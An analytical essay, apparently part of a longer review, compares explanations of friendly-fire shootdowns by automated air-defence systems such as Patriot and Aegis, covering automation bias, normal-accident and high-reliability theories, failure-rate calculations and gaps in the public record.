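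Ding's theory predicts that investigators will find hazards that people knew about, or could have discovered, before the weapon entered service. Patriot's confusion of aircraft with anti-radiation missiles fits this very well, because testers had seen it before 2003 but nobody corrected it or included it in crew training. The false missile track in the F/A-18 case fits badly, and Ding concedes that developers would have struggled to foresee it. The missing communications equipment in the Tornado case was a deployment problem.

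The theory also predicts that software will be safer if its developers work closely with users throughout. Ding's example is a planning tool that the US Air Force used to schedule flights during the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. When it began to fail under the load, the developers used feedback from the people running the operation to repair it within 12 hours. This shows the value of quick repairs, but the tool did not have to distinguish friends from enemies. Dhahran, which Ding uses to introduce his argument, is also a warning about quick repairs. According to Robert Skeel, the clock error there became dangerous because programmers had updated only part of the code.

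Ding therefore places the decisive moment of control in how weapons are developed and bought, while Bode and Watts place it in how they are used. A better display on the Vincennes might have prevented the false report of a descent, which supports Ding's view. The crew that shot down the Tornado needed a way to question a symbol on the night, whatever the history of the software, which supports Bode and Watts. The practical choice is partly whether to put political effort into rules for using weapons or into reforming how armies buy them.

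### Patriot, Aegis and the Gettysburg

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the US Army, which operates Patriot, with the US Navy, which operates Aegis. The paper points out that the two systems have similar capabilities. Both can identify targets and launch missiles without human input while a person watches and can intervene. Any difference in how their crews behave is therefore probably due to how each service trains and organises them.

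Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics found that training relied on "rote drills". On Aegis ships, the Navy gave several sailors a part in identifying each aircraft and warned them in a 1991 manual that their identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might well be faulty. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy as biased towards the human. Patriot crews would therefore tend to accept wrong information from the machine, and Aegis crews to reject or misread correct information.

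The shootdowns of 2003 and 1988 match this description, but they can't test it because it was based on them. The Gettysburg's shootdown of the Super Hornet can test it because it happened a month after the comparison appeared. It counts against the contrast, because an Aegis crew repeated the Patriot crew's mistake and, according to investigators, relied too much on the ship's technology. The crew did not know that its IFF was failing, although the old manual had told sailors to expect this.

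The manual may help to explain the mistake. Although it taught sailors to doubt their equipment when they had time, it adds that if time is short and no correct IFF reply arrives, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Still, a manual from 1991 can't show what the Gettysburg's crew learned decades later, or what the Vincennes's crew had learned before 1988.

Part of the contrast still holds, because people on the Gettysburg, not the software, decided to fire. But a service that prefers human decisions gains little if the people deciding depend on the same faulty equipment. The Navy crew could be called untypical because its strike group had trained together so little, but the Patriot crew could be excused in the same way because its communications equipment had not arrived.

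The Gettysburg accident fits every explanation, so it does little to decide between them. Hawley could point to an unprepared crew with misplaced trust, Ding to a software fault that affected ships across the fleet, and Bode and Watts to operators who did not understand the condition of their own system. Studying ships that had the same IFF fault but held their fire would be more informative, because researchers could ask what those crews did differently.

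### Are such accidents inevitable?

An older dispute about hazardous technology underlies these explanations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways nobody predicted. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the results "normal accidents" because they follow from the system's design, not because they are common.

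*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a necessary valve closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A pressure valve then stuck open, and its light also failed. These failures took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the one stuck open.

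Other researchers, including Todd LaPorte and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that run dangerous systems with very few accidents, such as air traffic control centres and aircraft carriers. These "high-reliability organisations" look for small errors before they grow, learn from near misses, and let experienced operators overrule procedure. Scharre gives the US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, as an example. The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. It then introduced SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine.

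The record is impressive, although submarine technology also improved over the same period. SUBSAFE covers design, materials, construction and testing, so it is a better model for keeping IFF equipment working than for deciding whether a blip is a missile. Scharre doubts that many military communities and countries could maintain such standards for autonomous weapons, which would also face enemies trying to make them fail.

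The two Patriot shootdowns largely fit different theories. The Tornado was lost mainly to hazards that people had already seen, so a more disciplined organisation might have prevented the loss. The F/A-18 shootdown looks more like a normal accident, because it arose from an unforeseen interaction between the automatic setting and the standby mode that commanders had introduced as a precaution. But a crew that had practised the new procedure would probably have known what "ready" meant. Hawley uses both theories, calling the shootdowns normal accidents and saying that Patriot units were not high-reliability organisations.

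In 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, killing ten sailors. The captain had grown used to running the ship's steering system in backup mode, partly because he did not understand some of the automated functions, and this removed built-in safeguards. Ding observes that high-reliability theory, which is optimistic about preventing accidents, treats freedom to bypass procedures as an advantage, but here it increased the danger.

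Neither theory is easy to refute. If a weapon has an accident, Perrow's followers can say it was bound to happen, and if it has none, they can say not enough time has passed. Their opponents can respond to any accident by saying the organisation was not reliable. In practice, both sides accept that good organisations have fewer accidents, but they disagree about whether the remaining accidents are acceptable for a particular weapon.

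Scharre answers that this depends on how much damage a weapon can do before a person stops it. In 2003 people halted Patriot after single mistakes, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have kept firing until it ran out of missiles. He adds that thousands of copies of a program may all make exactly the same mistake, which is very unlikely with thousands of people. This is a good argument for keeping a person able to intervene, but it is weaker when all the crews have learned from the same syllabus to trust the same symbol, because they will then make similar mistakes.

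### Two shootdowns and several failure rates

Patriot's failure rate depends on what is counted as an opportunity to fail. In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi missiles and fired on two allied aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (individual flights). The two firings on allied aircraft are a much larger fraction of Patriot's engagements than of coalition sorties.

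| Two shootdowns divided by | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot engagements | 11 | 18%, or about 1 in 6 |
| Coalition sorties | 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Every possible pairing of a sortie with one of 60 Patriot units | 2.46 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |

The rate per engagement is about 3,700 times the rate per sortie. Ding gives a higher rate per engagement, 25 per cent, because he counts three incidents in 12 engagements. The third is the F-16 case, in which the aircraft fired and Patriot did not. The pairings in the last row are only an illustration, since most Patriot units never saw most flights, but the Defense Science Board also put the possible observations of friendly aircraft "in the millions". The Board used 60 Patriot units, while the figures in the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) add up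 to 54 batteries, but this difference changes the result very little.

A commander can use the rate per engagement to see how often Patriot launches were aimed at friendly aircraft. This rate depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 500 missiles and Patriot had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have made up 0.4 per cent of engagements, even though the crews would have been no better. The rate per sortie is closer to the risk a pilot faced on each flight, but it makes Patriot look safer than it was. According to Hawley, Patriot did not fire again after the F/A-18 shootdown on 2 April, so later flights increased the denominator after most of the danger had passed. If pilots flew equally often throughout the 30-day campaign, the rate up to that date was about one shootdown per 10,000 sorties.

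Two events are also too few for a precise estimate. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for two failures in 11 engagements runs from about 2 to 52 per cent. This interval assumes that the incidents were independent, but they were not, because the response to the first changed how crews operated before the second.

None of these rates measures how well crews supervised the system, which depends on the share of its mistakes they caught. Two friendly aircraft would be lost if Patriot wrongly labelled four as threats and crews caught two of the errors, or if it wrongly labelled 200 and crews caught 198. Supervision would have failed in half of cases in the first example and in 1 per cent in the second.

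### What the public record leaves out

Secrecy explains some of the missing information, but even the Defense Science Board, which had access to classified material, often found the data insufficient to "pin down the exact causes of failure". Theories about these accidents sometimes rest on uncertain accounts. In the F/A-18 case, for example, CNA describes a system that classified the jet as a missile, while Hawley describes a false track where there was no missile. The first account suggests that the crew should have checked the jet's identity, and the second that they should have checked whether the track was real.

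Reports of near misses seldom reach the public. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of "close calls" with friendly aircraft in 1991, and Scharre reports that Patriot units repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Ding quotes a pilot who complained that Patriots were "locking us up on a regular basis" in 2003. These remarks suggest that the two shootdowns were part of a larger problem, but nobody has published a count of near misses.

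Successful supervision leaves even less evidence. When an operator rejects a false track, the aircraft lands and there is no accident to investigate. The captain of the frigate Sides correctly judged Flight 655 to be no threat, and outsiders know this only because a nearby ship shot it down. A well-known exception is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose early-warning computer reported five American missiles in 1983. He reasoned that a real first strike would not consist of five missiles and reported a malfunction. His decision became famous because the alternative might have been nuclear war, whereas a Patriot operator's decision not to fire at a Tornado is unlikely to be widely publicized.

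Supervision looks worse than it is because the record omits successful interventions, and better than it is because the record also omits near misses in which only luck prevented a death. Nobody can say which effect is larger without the logs.

### Repeated cases and incident databases

All four explanations use the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and three also use the Vincennes accident. New evidence that investigators had misunderstood either accident would therefore weaken several of the explanations at once. Because they share this evidence, their agreement that crews trusted Patriot too much does not amount to four independent findings.

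The studies also draw on one another. Scharre thanked Hawley for comments on his report and later wrote the preface to Hawley's *Patriot Wars*. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita support their account of Patriot with two remarks. The first, attributed to one researcher, is a sentence of Scharre's that quotes Hawley. The second, attributed to "a later researcher", closely matches a sentence in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is probably the best-informed public source on the subject, but studies that repeat his claims do not corroborate them. The studies also repeat errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write, incorrectly, that Aegis had identified Flight 655 as a civilian aircraft, and the later study of West Point cadets, which Lauren Kahn also co-wrote, makes the same mistake.

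Public incident databases could reduce this dependence by making less familiar cases easier to find. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, also includes the failure at Dhahran. Its record repeats a 2004 article from The Register, a technology news site, which quotes the 1992 GAO report, so the record, the article and the report should count as one source. The database's total also depends on what its editors choose to include, and they included Dhahran although the fault involved nothing that most people would now call AI.

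Researchers can use a database built from published reports to compare descriptions of an accident, notice that a type of fault has occurred before, and trace a claim to its source. The database can't provide a failure rate, because more entries may mean more accidents, more weapons in use or simply more press coverage. It also can't include a false track that an operator rejected unless the armed force that holds the log releases it.
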